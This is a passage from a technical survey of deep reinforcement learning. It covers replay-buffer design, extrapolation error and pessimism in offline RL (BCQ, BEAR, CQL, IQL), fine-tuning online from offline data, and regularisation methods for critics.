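If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the algorithm deletes the oldest transitions until $D$ no longer exceeds it. The buffer can therefore grow while the policy is stable and shrink when the policy changes quickly. RLx2 has to guard against old actions because it uses multi-step targets.

The threshold has to allow for exploration noise. With noise of 0.1 on each of Half-Cheetah's six joints, $D$ would average about 0.24 even if the policy had never changed. RLx2 made networks 7.5 to 20 times smaller with less than a 3% loss in performance, but that result comes from the whole method, including how it chooses connections, and not just from the buffer.

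### Compressing the buffer

Deleting old transitions loses their coverage. *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the coverage of a large buffer in much less space. Keeping only every tenth transition would save space but create a serious problem. The target for a stored transition uses the value of the next state and action, and if the transition that starts there is gone, training never corrects that value directly. The researchers call such targets unanchored. The problem resembles that of the unseen next action, except that the next state is missing too.

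Endpoint Replay joins the stored transitions into a chain. As experience leaves a small recent buffer, the algorithm combines each run of $n$ steps into one long transition:

$$\Big(s_t,\;a_t,\;\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k},\;s_{t+n},\;a_{t+n}\Big)$$

The next stored transition starts at $(s_{t+n},a_{t+n})$, so training also updates every value that appears in a target. A target needs no such value when the episode ends.

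To test the flaw in isolation, Panahi and colleagues collected 1,000 transitions from a fixed policy in Pinball, a game in which the agent steers a ball past obstacles. They trained critics on about 100 transitions, either single steps or a chain of ten-step links, with the same states and actions appearing in the targets. The critic trained on single steps diverged, while the one trained on the chain learned accurate values. Since the policy never changed, missing transitions were enough to cause the divergence.

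When the policy is improving, a ten-step reward from an old policy tends to underestimate what the current policy would earn over those steps. Endpoint Replay compensates by weighting positive TD errors by $\tau>0.5$ and negative ones by $1-\tau$. If an action is followed by returns of 0 and 10 equally often, the ordinary squared loss gives a value of 5, and $\tau=0.7$ gives 7. The higher value makes sense if the difference in returns comes from better later actions, but it is wrong if the difference comes from luck, so the researchers warn against using the method in highly random environments.

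On Atari, a buffer of 10,000 recent transitions and 90,000 ten-step links, which together span about 910,000 steps, replaced the usual buffer of a million transitions. Each batch of 32 contains 28 recent transitions and 4 links. With one update every four steps, the algorithm draws each recent transition 7 times on average and each link 10 times, close to the 8 draws per transition with the usual buffer.

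The compressed buffer scored slightly higher overall than the full one across 12 games with ten runs each, doing better on six games, worse on five and the same on one. A compressed buffer with 20,000 entries, 50 times smaller than the full buffer, beat recent-only buffers of the same size but did not quite match the full buffer. Random samples of single transitions from the agent's whole history did poorly, even though they covered more of it. Tests that removed parts of the method showed that the links between states and the uneven loss mattered most.

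### Replay in language-model training

Some recent methods for training language models to reason also use replay, but with a small buffer of recent data. They build on the widely used method GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such groups with the most recent groups that have both right and wrong answers. It takes these from a first-in, first-out buffer that holds at most one batch, and uses importance weights to correct for changes in the policy since they were generated. These methods use policy gradients, and most learn no TD critic. Old data can still bias GRPO's policy updates, but GRPO learns no value function, so it has no bootstrapped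 value estimates for the data to distort.

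## What happens when the data are fixed in advance

Even a stale replay buffer keeps receiving new transitions while the agent runs, and some of them correct the critic's errors. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy still changes during training but the dataset does not, so no new transitions can correct the values of overrated actions. The current-policy TD error is still defined, but measuring it would require running the policy, which offline training does not allow.

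A fixed dataset also separates two kinds of distribution shift. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that every next state in a target comes from the dataset. Training therefore uses the critic's values at unseen actions but never at unseen states. Unseen states become a problem later, when the finished policy runs.

### Extrapolation error

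Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for errors in value estimates that arise because the dataset does not match the states and actions of the current policy. They list three causes:

- The dataset may lack a state-action pair, so the critic's value there is a guess from similar pairs.
- The recorded outcomes of a random event may be unrepresentative. An action that pays 10 half the time is worth 5, but a dataset with two successes in three attempts puts it at 6.7.
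- The loss weights each pair by its share of the dataset, not by its share of the current policy's steps.

Missing pairs and mismatched weights contribute to the shift part of the TD error gap. Unrepresentative outcomes contribute to the memorisation part, because the errors they cause would show up on fresh data from the same collection policies.

When a table stores the values, the error has an exact definition:

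$$\epsilon(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-Q^\pi_{\mathcal B}(s,a)$$

Here $Q^\pi_{\mathcal B}$ is the policy's value in an imaginary environment whose outcomes follow the frequencies in the dataset $\mathcal B$. In that environment, taking an action that the dataset doesn't record for the current state ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that action's initial value in the table. If the real environment is deterministic, the error is zero for every reward function only when the policy visits only state-action pairs in the dataset.

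To see how much this matters for neural networks, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG, the single-critic predecessor of TD3, on three kinds of data from Hopper:

- **Final buffer:** a million transitions from another DDPG agent's whole training run, with strong exploration noise.
- **Concurrent:** the growing buffer of a DDPG agent that trains at the same time. Both agents learn from this buffer, but only one of them acts.
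- **Imitation:** a million transitions from a fully trained DDPG agent.

In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. Neither the varied data in the final buffer nor the expert data prevented this. In the imitation experiment, the offline agent soon preferred actions the expert never took, because the critic extrapolated high values to them and the data contained no examples to correct those values.

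The concurrent experiment is the most surprising because one agent succeeded and another failed, even though both used the same algorithm and data. The performance gap appeared in every trial, while the acting agent's value estimates stayed stable.

DDPG lacks the protection that later algorithms get from using the lower of two value estimates, but the problem is not limited to it. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained SAC on expert data from Half-Cheetah. The returns were negative, while the critic's values were large and positive. Using more expert data, which would normally reduce memorisation, did not close the gap.

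### The tandem experiments

The concurrent experiment does not show what causes the passive agent's poor performance. The cause could be the agent's own bad targets, the data, or the way its network generalises. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested these possibilities on Atari with pairs of agents that use Double DQN, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimation. The active agent plays the game, and both agents train on identical batches in the same order. Their networks initially differ only in their random weights.

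The passive agent usually did far worse than the active agent. Across 57 games, the two agents' preferred actions differed in more than 75% of states on average after 100 million steps. Their values tended to agree for the actions the active agent usually took, but less so for the others. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimation grew with training.

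To test whether bad bootstrap targets caused the passive agent's failure, Ostrovski and colleagues trained it on the active agent's targets, so that both networks had the same inputs and targets throughout. The passive agent stopped overestimating values, but its scores improved only a little, except on easy games such as Pong. Bootstrapping therefore worsens the value estimates but is not the main cause of the poor play.

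**Data distribution.** The active agent takes a random action with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the one with the highest value. Raising $\varepsilon$ brought the passive agent's score closer to the active agent's. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, which makes sense because it does not add examples of other actions. Enlarging the passive agent's buffer from one million to four million transitions mostly delayed the failure. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues had reported good offline results on Atari using all the data from runs of 200 million steps. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect the difference comes from those much larger datasets.

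A stricter version of the experiment removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained one agent, copied it, and froze the original. The copy then trained on data from the original's continued play. At the start of this training, the copy's policy matched the collection policy, so the shift part of its TD error gap was essentially zero. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

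The collapse also occurred when the copy only had to learn the value of the frozen policy, either with bootstrapped targets that used the recorded next actions or by fitting the observed returns directly. The copy fitted the frozen policy's data well but gave badly wrong values to actions that policy rarely took, so choosing the highest-valued action produced a bad policy. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 18 possible actions, the frozen policy takes each non-preferred action about once in 1,800 visits to a state. If the copy switches to one of these actions, the ratio of the chosen action's probability under the copy's policy to its frequency in the data jumps from about 1 to about 1,800.

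**Function approximation.** On small control tasks, the performance gap between the active and passive agents shrank with wider networks and grew with deeper ones. On Atari, sharing the active agent's lower layers also narrowed the gap, and the passive agent matched the active one when it trained only the final layer. More updates per step made the passive agent worse, so insufficient training was not the problem.

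When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless strong regularisation or other built-in constraints prevent it. Their evidence is strongest for DQN-style agents with a few discrete actions. Continuous actions leave far more room for extrapolation, so bad targets may matter more there.

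### Keeping the policy near the data

Suppose in some state the collection policy took action A 90% of the time and action B 10%. A is worth 0 and B is worth 10. The policy never took action C, which is worth −5, but the critic extrapolates that it is worth 15. An ordinary actor chooses C, and because the data are fixed, no new transition will correct the critic's estimate.

Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), the remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, considers only actions that resemble those in the dataset. A generative model $G$ learns to imitate the recorded actions. At each state, the algorithm samples $n$ candidates from it, adjusts each slightly, and takes the one with the highest value:

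$$\pi(s)=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a_i+\xi(s,a_i)}Q_\theta\big(s,\,a_i+\xi(s,a_i)\big),\qquad a_i\sim G(s),\quad i=1,\dots,n$$

The adjustment $\xi$ cannot exceed a limit $\Phi$. With $n=1$ and $\Phi=0$, BCQ copies the data. With many candidates and a large $\Phi$, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. In the example, ten candidates without adjustment would include B 65% of the time, giving an average reward of 6.5, compared with 1 for the collection policy.

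On all the tasks in the 2019 study, BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data, and its value estimates were stable. One dataset held 100,000 transitions from an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy otherwise, and BCQ did much better than this noisy demonstrator. Plain imitation was still best on clean expert data.

The constraint costs more when the data are poor. If the collection policy acts at random, a policy that has to resemble it will also act largely at random. Kumar and colleagues designed BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction) to avoid this. BEAR restricts which actions the policy may take, but not how often it takes them. In the example, the policy could always choose B and collect the full 10. The actor solves

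$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\Big[\min_j Q_j(s,a)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D}\big[\mathrm{MMD}(\mathcal D(s),\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now a tolerance, set to 0.05. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between two sets of sampled actions. With only four or five samples it responds mainly to actions outside the range of the data, and less to differences in frequency.

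A bound in the same paper describes the compromise. Let $\Pi$ be the set of allowed policies, $C(\Pi)$ their concentrability coefficient, and $\bar\delta$ the average Bellman error on the dataset's states for the worst allowed choice of actions. Let $b(\Pi)$ measure how much value the restriction sacrifices at a single step. The eventual shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left[C(\Pi)\,\bar\delta+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,b(\Pi)\right]$$

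Allowing more policies raises $C(\Pi)$ and lowers $b(\Pi)$. The bound is too loose to give useful numbers because its leading factor is 9,900 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Trained on a million transitions from partly trained policies, BEAR beat both BCQ and unmodified TD3 by large margins. BCQ's score often followed that of plain imitation. On random data, BCQ did poorly but unmodified TD3 often did well. Random data cover every action, so this supports the view that actions missing from the data cause most of the trouble with learning from a fixed dataset.

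BCQ and BEAR both limit the action ratio, which also limits how much of the shift part comes from new actions. Small differences in action can still lead to new states, so Kumar and colleagues suggest that future work constrain the states directly. Neither constraint prevents the critic from memorising its dataset.

### Penalising values at unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the critic instead of the actor. It lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises those of recorded actions:

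$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\nu(\cdot\mid s)}[Q_\theta(s,a)]-\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}[Q_\theta(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q_\theta(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The distribution $\nu$ puts most of its weight on actions with high values, such as those the current policy would choose. For a table of values, setting the derivative to zero shows what the penalty does:

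$$Q(s,a)=y-\alpha\left(\frac{\nu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

The penalty grows with the action ratio. In the example, suppose the policy always chooses B. At $\alpha=0.5$, B's value falls from 10 to 5.5 and A's rises from 0 to 0.5, so B still has the higher value. At $\alpha=1$ both values are 1, and a stronger penalty would push the policy back towards A. If the policy chooses C, C's value falls without limit, because no recorded transition counteracts the penalty. A network that generalises between actions would reduce all these changes.

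Kumar and colleagues prove that, when $\nu$ equals the policy and $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's average value under the critic does not exceed its true value, though the critic can still overestimate individual actions. The $\alpha$ required is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a state, so a state with 4 visits needs an $\alpha$ five times as large as a state with 100. This part of the guarantee covers errors from small samples, so it is also relevant to memorisation.

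CQL replaces the critic's overestimates at unseen actions with underestimates. This stops the actor from choosing those actions, but it leaves the critic inaccurate there and does not necessarily reduce the current-policy TD error. The penalty also lowers the values of good actions that are rare in the data. In the example, B's value falls by nine times $\alpha$ because B appears in only 10% of the data. Nevertheless, in the original experiments CQL often learned policies with two to five times the final return of earlier methods, and it was the only method to beat plain imitation on several datasets from human operators.

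In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to make the conservative critic less pessimistic by combining it with targets that include several recorded steps. Uncorrected multi-step targets pull the values towards those of the collection policy. This bias is normally unwanted, but offline it helps keep the policy near the data, so the critic can be less pessimistic. Their method consistently beat one-step methods on D4RL, the standard collection of offline datasets.

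### Avoiding unseen actions altogether

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, remove unseen actions from the targets. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains a second network, $V(s)$, to estimate the value of the better recorded actions in each state. It uses an asymmetric squared loss like the one in Endpoint Replay, and the critic then uses $V$ in its target:

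$$L_V=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\,|\tau-\mathbb 1(u<0)|\,u^2\big],\quad u=Q(s,a)-V(s),\qquad L_Q=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

At $\tau=0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions, and it approaches the highest of those values as $\tau$ approaches 1. In the example, $V$ is 1 at $\tau=0.5$, 5 at $\tau=0.9$ and 9.2 at $\tau=0.99$. The separate network matters because outcomes can be random. The asymmetric loss compares actions, while the ordinary squared loss for $Q$ averages over lucky and unlucky outcomes.

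The policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by $\exp(\kappa(Q(s,a)-V(s)))$. With $\tau=0.9$, B's value is 5 above $V$ and A's is 5 below. The policy would choose B 23% of the time at $\kappa=0.1$ and almost always at $\kappa=1$.

IQL prevents errors at unseen actions from spreading through the targets, so it addresses the harm that action shift does to training. It does not correct the critic's values at those actions, but neither the targets nor the imitation step uses those values. The policy can still reach states that are missing from the dataset, and the critic can still memorise the data.

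How much poor data hurts performance depends on how rare the good actions are. In IQL, a low $\tau$ undervalues them, while a high $\tau$ relies on a few transitions whose values may be wrong. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that a high $\tau$ lowered IQL's total return across tasks by 16.2%, and that leaving out reward normalisation lowered it by 17.2%.

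A simpler way to avoid unseen actions is to learn the values of the policy that collected the data and improve on that policy once. Kostrikov and colleagues found that such single-step methods work well on D4RL's locomotion tasks but very poorly on its ant mazes, where the agent must join parts of different recorded routes. IQL can join them because each update to $V$ lets a good action raise the values of earlier states.

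### When to stop training

An offline agent can keep training on the same data indefinitely, and its policy may get worse as it does. Kumar and colleagues reported that even BEAR sometimes degraded over long runs, and they called for a stopping rule based on something like validation error. Held-out transitions cannot fully provide one, because they don't capture the part of the gap caused by distribution shift. Running each saved policy in the environment would show when to stop, but offline learning is meant to avoid collecting that experience. Methods that estimate a policy's return from other policies' data have not been reliable across tasks.

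In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed a rule for CQL that needs no new data. They track the critic's average value on the dataset. If it rises and then falls while the training loss becomes very low, they diagnose overfitting and choose the policy from around the peak. The average falls because CQL keeps lowering the values of actions the policy favours, and those low values enter the targets and eventually reduce the values of recorded actions too. This warning sign is specific to conservative critics, since overfitting or divergence in an ordinary critic may come with rising values.

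In simulated robot tasks, the pattern appeared most clearly with only 50 or 100 recorded episodes, and the rule selected policies that were close to the best in the run. The researchers then trained a real robot arm to pick up and place an object, using 200 episodes from a scripted policy that succeeded 35% of the time. They also tested regularising the critic with a variational information bottleneck, which adds noise to the critic's features and limits how much information they carry.

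| Training epoch | Successes in nine trials, plain CQL | Successes in nine trials, with the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 3 |
| 75 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 4 | 7 |
| 200 | 2 | 7 |

The rule selected epoch 50 for plain CQL, which was the best of the four. But each policy had only nine trials, and by an exact test, two equally good policies would differ by at least as much as seven successes versus two about 6% of the time. With the bottleneck, the choice of stopping point mattered much less after epoch 50.

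A low return can also come from underfitting. On two other real-robot tasks, CQL's average value never fell and its TD error stayed high, which the researchers read as underfitting. The robot failed all 12 trials on each task. Stopping training early would have been the wrong response, since with a larger policy network the robot succeeded in 9 of 12 trials on one task and 8 of 12 on the other.

### Starting online training from offline data

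Once the agent can act again, it can test the actions it overrates. The offline data are still useful, particularly for finding rare rewards, but they can far outnumber the new data. If the dataset holds a million transitions and the agent has collected 10,000, only about 1% of each uniformly sampled batch is new.

RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), introduced by Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, draws half of every batch from the prior data and half from new data. In this case it would use each new transition 100 times as often as each old one. The same proportion of self-generated data eliminated the tandem gap on Atari, though Ball and colleagues arrived at the equal split separately.

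RLPD does no offline training and places no constraint on the policy. It trains a new SAC agent with a large ensemble of critics and several updates per step. Sampling old and new data equally was not enough on the harder tasks, where the critic's values diverged. Layer normalisation fixed this by limiting how large the values can get at unseen actions, much like the normalisation used by Hussing and colleagues. The agent can still try unfamiliar actions, which corrects their values. RLPD improved on earlier methods by up to 2.5 times across the benchmarks. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training real robots, adopted it as its core algorithm.

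A different approach is to train a policy and critic offline and then continue online without the dataset. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that on a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of agents trained with two existing methods, CQL and IQL, fell almost to zero at the start of online training and did not recover. CalQL, a version of CQL designed for later online training, recovered but struggled to improve on its offline performance.

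The researchers varied the share of offline data in each batch from 0% to 25% and measured the TD error on both kinds of data. The error on the online data stayed small in every case, but the error on the offline data grew as the offline share fell. Low error on the online data did not prevent the policy from collapsing.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a downward spiral in the value estimates. Offline training gives low values to unfamiliar actions. The agent's first online transitions lead to such actions, so their targets are too low. The critic fits these targets and spreads the underestimates to other states and actions. If the algorithm keeps penalising unseen actions, the values fall further. The TD error can stay small throughout because the estimates and targets fall together.

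WSRL (warm-start reinforcement learning) first runs the frozen offline policy for 5,000 steps to fill a new buffer. This gives the critic data from the policy it has to evaluate before that policy begins to change. WSRL then trains with ordinary SAC, using ten critics, layer normalisation and a UTD ratio of 4, and never uses the offline data again. It learned faster and reached higher performance than earlier methods, including those that kept the dataset.

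Zhou and colleagues also conclude that keeping offline data slows later learning. They base this on three tasks where RLPD, starting from scratch, overtook CalQL with retained data. But RLPD also draws half of each batch from the offline data, so the comparison is stronger evidence against continued pessimism than against keeping the offline data.

### Value learning or policy learning

The remedies so far assume that a bad critic is what limits offline learning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* by training the critic and policy on different amounts of data. The bottleneck is value learning if more data for the critic improves the result, or policy learning if more data for the policy does. They did 15,488 runs in eight environments, using methods whose critics never depend on the policy.

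The method used to train the policy from the critic often affected performance more than the method used to train the critic. The researchers compared IQL's weighted imitation with directly training the actor to choose actions the critic values more highly, while staying near the recorded actions. The second method did at least as well in 15 of 16 settings. On one walking task, replacing weighted imitation raised the score from 99 to 191 with the same IQL critic. Weighted imitation can also overfit, because a few transitions with large weights dominate training. A transition with weight $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight $e^2$.

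Park and colleagues then measured how far the policy's actions were from an expert's on training states, held-out states, and states the policy itself visited. These three errors are the policy's counterparts to the critic's three TD errors. As agents continued training online, in many tasks the error on the policy's own states fell while the other two stayed flat. That error was also the best predictor of performance. The policies already did about as well as they could on familiar states, so their performance was limited by how they acted in new ones. Datasets with wider coverage accordingly worked better than datasets with better actions but less variety.

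Extrapolation error remains important despite these results. All the critics in the study avoided unseen actions during training, so the researchers had already removed the cause of the failures that Fujimoto and colleagues saw. The researchers also found that nudging the policy's actions towards higher critic values at test time improved many results, without further training of the critic. The critic must therefore have been fairly informative in the states the policy visited, at least about small changes of action.

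Pessimism could still make it harder to handle new situations. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of pessimism matters more than its strength. They train a two-jointed arm to reach a central point from four positions 90 degrees apart, then test it from every angle. If the values are too low in the same pattern at all four positions, the network can still learn that rotation makes no difference, but if gaps in the dataset make the pattern uneven, it may learn a false distinction between positions.

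They prove that symmetrical pessimism of any size can allow optimal generalisation, while even mild pessimism can prevent it if it is uneven. The proofs assume infinitely wide networks trained to match given values, so they don't cover critics that learn by bootstrapping. In experiments with ordinary networks, symmetrical pessimism ten times larger than the highest return did little harm, and uneven pessimism did more harm as it grew. With IQL and CQL, the best remedy was training the policy to act consistently across rotated states, which fits Park and colleagues' emphasis on policy learning.

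The strongest evidence for a critic bottleneck comes from long tasks with rare rewards. In *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Kang, Kim and Oh (2026) plotted the values that agents learned in a maze. A standard network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line but on the far side of a wall. The critic had generalised wrongly between states, and none of the constraints on actions would prevent that.

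When the researchers kept the training objective and replaced the network with one designed to represent travel distances, most of the leakage disappeared. That network did worse than a standard one on robot manipulation, however. Their own design computes the value of state $s$ for goal $g$ as a distance between two learned representations:

$$V(s,g)=-\lVert\varphi_S(s)-\varphi_G(g)\rVert_2$$

With the rest of the algorithm unchanged, the network beat the alternatives on four datasets that included mazes and manipulation. The full method had the best result on 20 of 22 datasets, but it adds a penalty on abrupt changes in value and a policy that sets intermediate goals, so that result cannot be attributed to the network alone.

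Park and colleagues found a similar exception. On a large ant maze with rare rewards, policies extracted from a critic that learned only the collection policy's values scored 0 with all three extraction methods, while those extracted from IQL's critic scored between 12 and 24. Changing the extraction method could not make up for the first critic's failure to propagate the reward back through the maze.

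## Regularisation, resets and selection by held-out error

An online agent has less need to stay near the stored actions than an offline one, because it can try other actions and learn from the results. Most remedies for online training instead change the critic or its update so that many updates on the same transitions do less damage. A remedy may reduce the memorisation part of the TD error gap, the shift part, or both. Returns alone do not show which part it reduced, and many of the original studies measured only returns and the bias of the critic's values.

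### Layer and batch normalisation

Layer normalisation takes the activations that one input produces in a layer, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. In a layer of 256 units, the resulting vector has length 16 (the square root of 256) before any learned rescaling, however extreme the input. The next layer can therefore produce a large value only if its own weights are large. This mainly limits inflated values at actions far from the data, so it should reduce the part of the gap due to distribution shift more than the part due to memorisation.

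Batch normalisation instead rescales each unit by its mean and standard deviation over a batch. In a critic this causes a problem, because the TD loss evaluates two groups of state-action pairs. The stored pairs contain old actions, while the next pairs contain actions from the current policy, so the same unit has different averages in the two groups. Bhatt, Argus and colleagues (2019), in *CrossNorm*, tried ordinary normalisation with DDPG on four MuJoCo tasks. Batch normalisation worked well on Ant and layer normalisation on Half-Cheetah, but neither gave consistent gains. The researchers then subtracted one shared mean from both groups:

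$$m=c\,\mathbb E\big[f(s,a)\big]+(1-c)\,\mathbb E\big[f(s',\pi(s'))\big]$$

Here $f$ is a unit's activation, and setting $c=0.5$ normalises the two groups as a single batch. DDPG without a target network learned nothing on any of the four tasks. With the shared normalisation, it trained stably and outperformed the original DDPG, which has a target network.

On a fixed buffer of a million transitions, subtracting the shared mean was enough by itself to prevent divergence. The earlier linear example, with a feature of 1 for the stored pair and 2 for the next pair, helps to explain this. Subtracting their mean of 1.5 changes the features to −0.5 and 0.5, and the update becomes

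$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\times\big(0.99\times0.5\,w+0.5\,w\big)\times(-0.5)\approx0.95\,w$$

The weight now shrinks by 5% per update. If the mean came only from the stored pair, that pair's feature would be 0 and $w$ would never change. Bhatt and colleagues found that learning converged on Baird's example and similar problems whenever the mean included the next pairs. The unseen action still has no target of its own, but its features now influence the update.

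*CrossQ* (Bhatt, Palenicek and colleagues, 2024) added batch normalisation to SAC. It removes the target network, normalises the stored and next state-action pairs together, and uses wider critic layers. On six MuJoCo tasks, CrossQ matched or beat REDQ and DroQ with one update per environment step to their 20, although REDQ learned faster at first on Ant. The paper reports training times on Humanoid of 35 minutes for CrossQ, 138 for REDQ and 27 for SAC. These results show that fast learning on these tasks does not require heavy reuse of data. Because CrossQ makes so few updates, they do not show whether batch normalisation protects a critic from heavy reuse.

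Palenicek and colleagues tested that separately. Besides the exploding bias described earlier, they found that CrossQ's critic weights grew much larger than SAC's, especially at high UTD ratios. Multiplying the weights before a normalisation layer by a constant leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by that constant. If the weights double, a plain gradient step changes the output only a quarter as much, and a step with Adam about half as much. The critic therefore learns more slowly as its weights grow, even though its nominal learning rate is constant.

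Their remedy, weight normalisation, holds the length of the weights fixed. On 15 DeepMind Control tasks, with ten seeds each, the agent then learned faster with each increase in the ratio from 1 to 10. At a ratio of 10, it was competitive with BRO and beat SAC with resets at a ratio of 32. It did badly on hopper-hop and on pendulum-swingup, where rewards are rare. Keeping the effective learning rate constant should mainly protect plasticity. The researchers did not measure held-out TD error, so it is unclear whether memorisation also fell.

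### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, in addition to the usual gradient step:

$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta-\eta\,g$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the decay and $g$ the step direction from the optimiser. Li and colleagues used $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.01$, so in a standard implementation each update removes three millionths of a weight. At a UTD ratio of 9, a weight that no gradient supported would shrink to about 7% of its size over 100,000 environment steps. A pattern that many transitions share keeps receiving gradients, while one that helps with only a few transitions tends to fade. Weight decay is therefore aimed at memorisation.

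Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each update, which makes it harder for the critic to rely on a single unit's response to a particular transition. DroQ, which Takuya Hiraoka and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines dropout with layer normalisation and a small ensemble. At a rate of 0.01, dropout removes 2.6 units on average from a layer of 256. Each pass through the network uses a slightly different critic, so dropout substitutes for some of REDQ's ten critics. DroQ was meant to need less computation than REDQ, but in Bhatt and colleagues' timings it took about as long on Humanoid and 28% longer on Ant.

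The best evidence that these remedies reduce memorisation comes from Li and colleagues, who trained differently regularised SAC agents at high UTD ratios on the same recorded transitions. On fish-swim, weight decay, dropout, DroQ and resets all lowered the held-out TD error. The method with the lowest held-out error on recorded data also tended to do well when it collected its own data. That method was weight decay on humanoid-run, and resets on fish-swim and hopper-hop. On some tasks, such as finger-turn_hard, the methods performed so similarly on recorded data that their errors gave little basis for choosing between them.

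In the same study, no regulariser was best on every task. Weight decay did well on DeepMind Control tasks but poorly on OpenAI Gym, while DroQ and resets did well on Gym but poorly on several DeepMind Control tasks.

### Ensembles and minimum targets

REDQ trains its ten critics on a shared target, the lower estimate from a random pair of them, and trains the actor on their average estimate. Chen and colleagues prove that, in a tabular version with independent critic errors, the target's average bias depends on the number of critics in the minimum but not on the size of the ensemble. Taking the minimum over more critics lowers the target. If the target averages over every possible pair, a larger ensemble reduces its variance. A researcher can therefore adjust bias and variance separately.

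In the earlier example of nine untried actions, an actor with a single critic picked an untried action 79% of the time. Averaging ten critics with independent errors would reduce that rate to less than 1%, because the standard deviation of the error would fall from 2 to 0.63. But REDQ's critics share their data and targets, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If the correlation between any two critics' errors on an action were 0.5, the actor would still pick an untried action 57% of the time.

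Chen and colleagues compared the critics' values with the current policy's returns. REDQ's bias was small, slightly negative and nearly uniform for most of training, unlike SAC's at the same UTD ratio. An agent that averaged ten critics without taking a minimum beat SAC on Ant but learned more slowly than REDQ. The bias measurements test the critic where the current policy uses it, which held-out transitions cannot do, but they do not separate errors caused by memorisation from errors caused by distribution shift.

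### Periodic resets

Resetting the networks while keeping the buffer removes memorised details, inflated values and damaged features, so it could reduce both parts of the gap. However, a reset doesn't add data for actions missing from the buffer, so a new critic may develop the same errors at those actions.

Resets also waste computation. An agent that resets every 200,000 steps at a UTD ratio of 9 discards the result of 1.8 million updates each time, and its returns drop until the new networks catch up. These drops matter less in simulation than on a robot that could fall. Palenicek and colleagues consider resetting a drastic intervention and note that it is still unclear why it works.

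### Large regularised critics

BRO (bigger, regularised, optimistic) is the 2024 SAC variant from the batch-size experiments. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes BRO's main contribution as a normalised residual network. In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, which makes a deep network easier to train. The normalisation lets the network grow without becoming unstable. According to *R2R2*, BRO and a similar design, SimBa, showed that regularised architectures can learn as efficiently as methods that train a model of the environment.

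SimbaV2, from 2025, is larger still and uses hyperspherical normalisation, which rescales vectors to a length of 1. Its critic predicts probabilities over a fixed set of possible values and averages the values, weighted by those probabilities. A version in *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* uses 101 values from −10 to 10. Its critic cannot output a value outside this range, so its estimates cannot diverge. It can still make serious errors within the range, such as estimating 9 when the true value is 2, and these would not look like divergence.

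BRC (bigger, regularised, categorical), a 2025 extension of these designs, also predicts a probability distribution over values and can learn one task or many. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) includes BRC among its strong baselines.

Low-rank adaptation limits how the critic can change by fixing a large weight matrix and training only a correction made from two much smaller matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 64 has about 3% as many trainable weights as the full matrix. On simulated locomotion tasks, SimbaV2 critics with low-rank updates reached an average return of 35.6, compared with 32.5 for the ordinary version and 33.4 for one with 90% of its connections removed. This suggests that a critic can benefit from a large network without training every weight.

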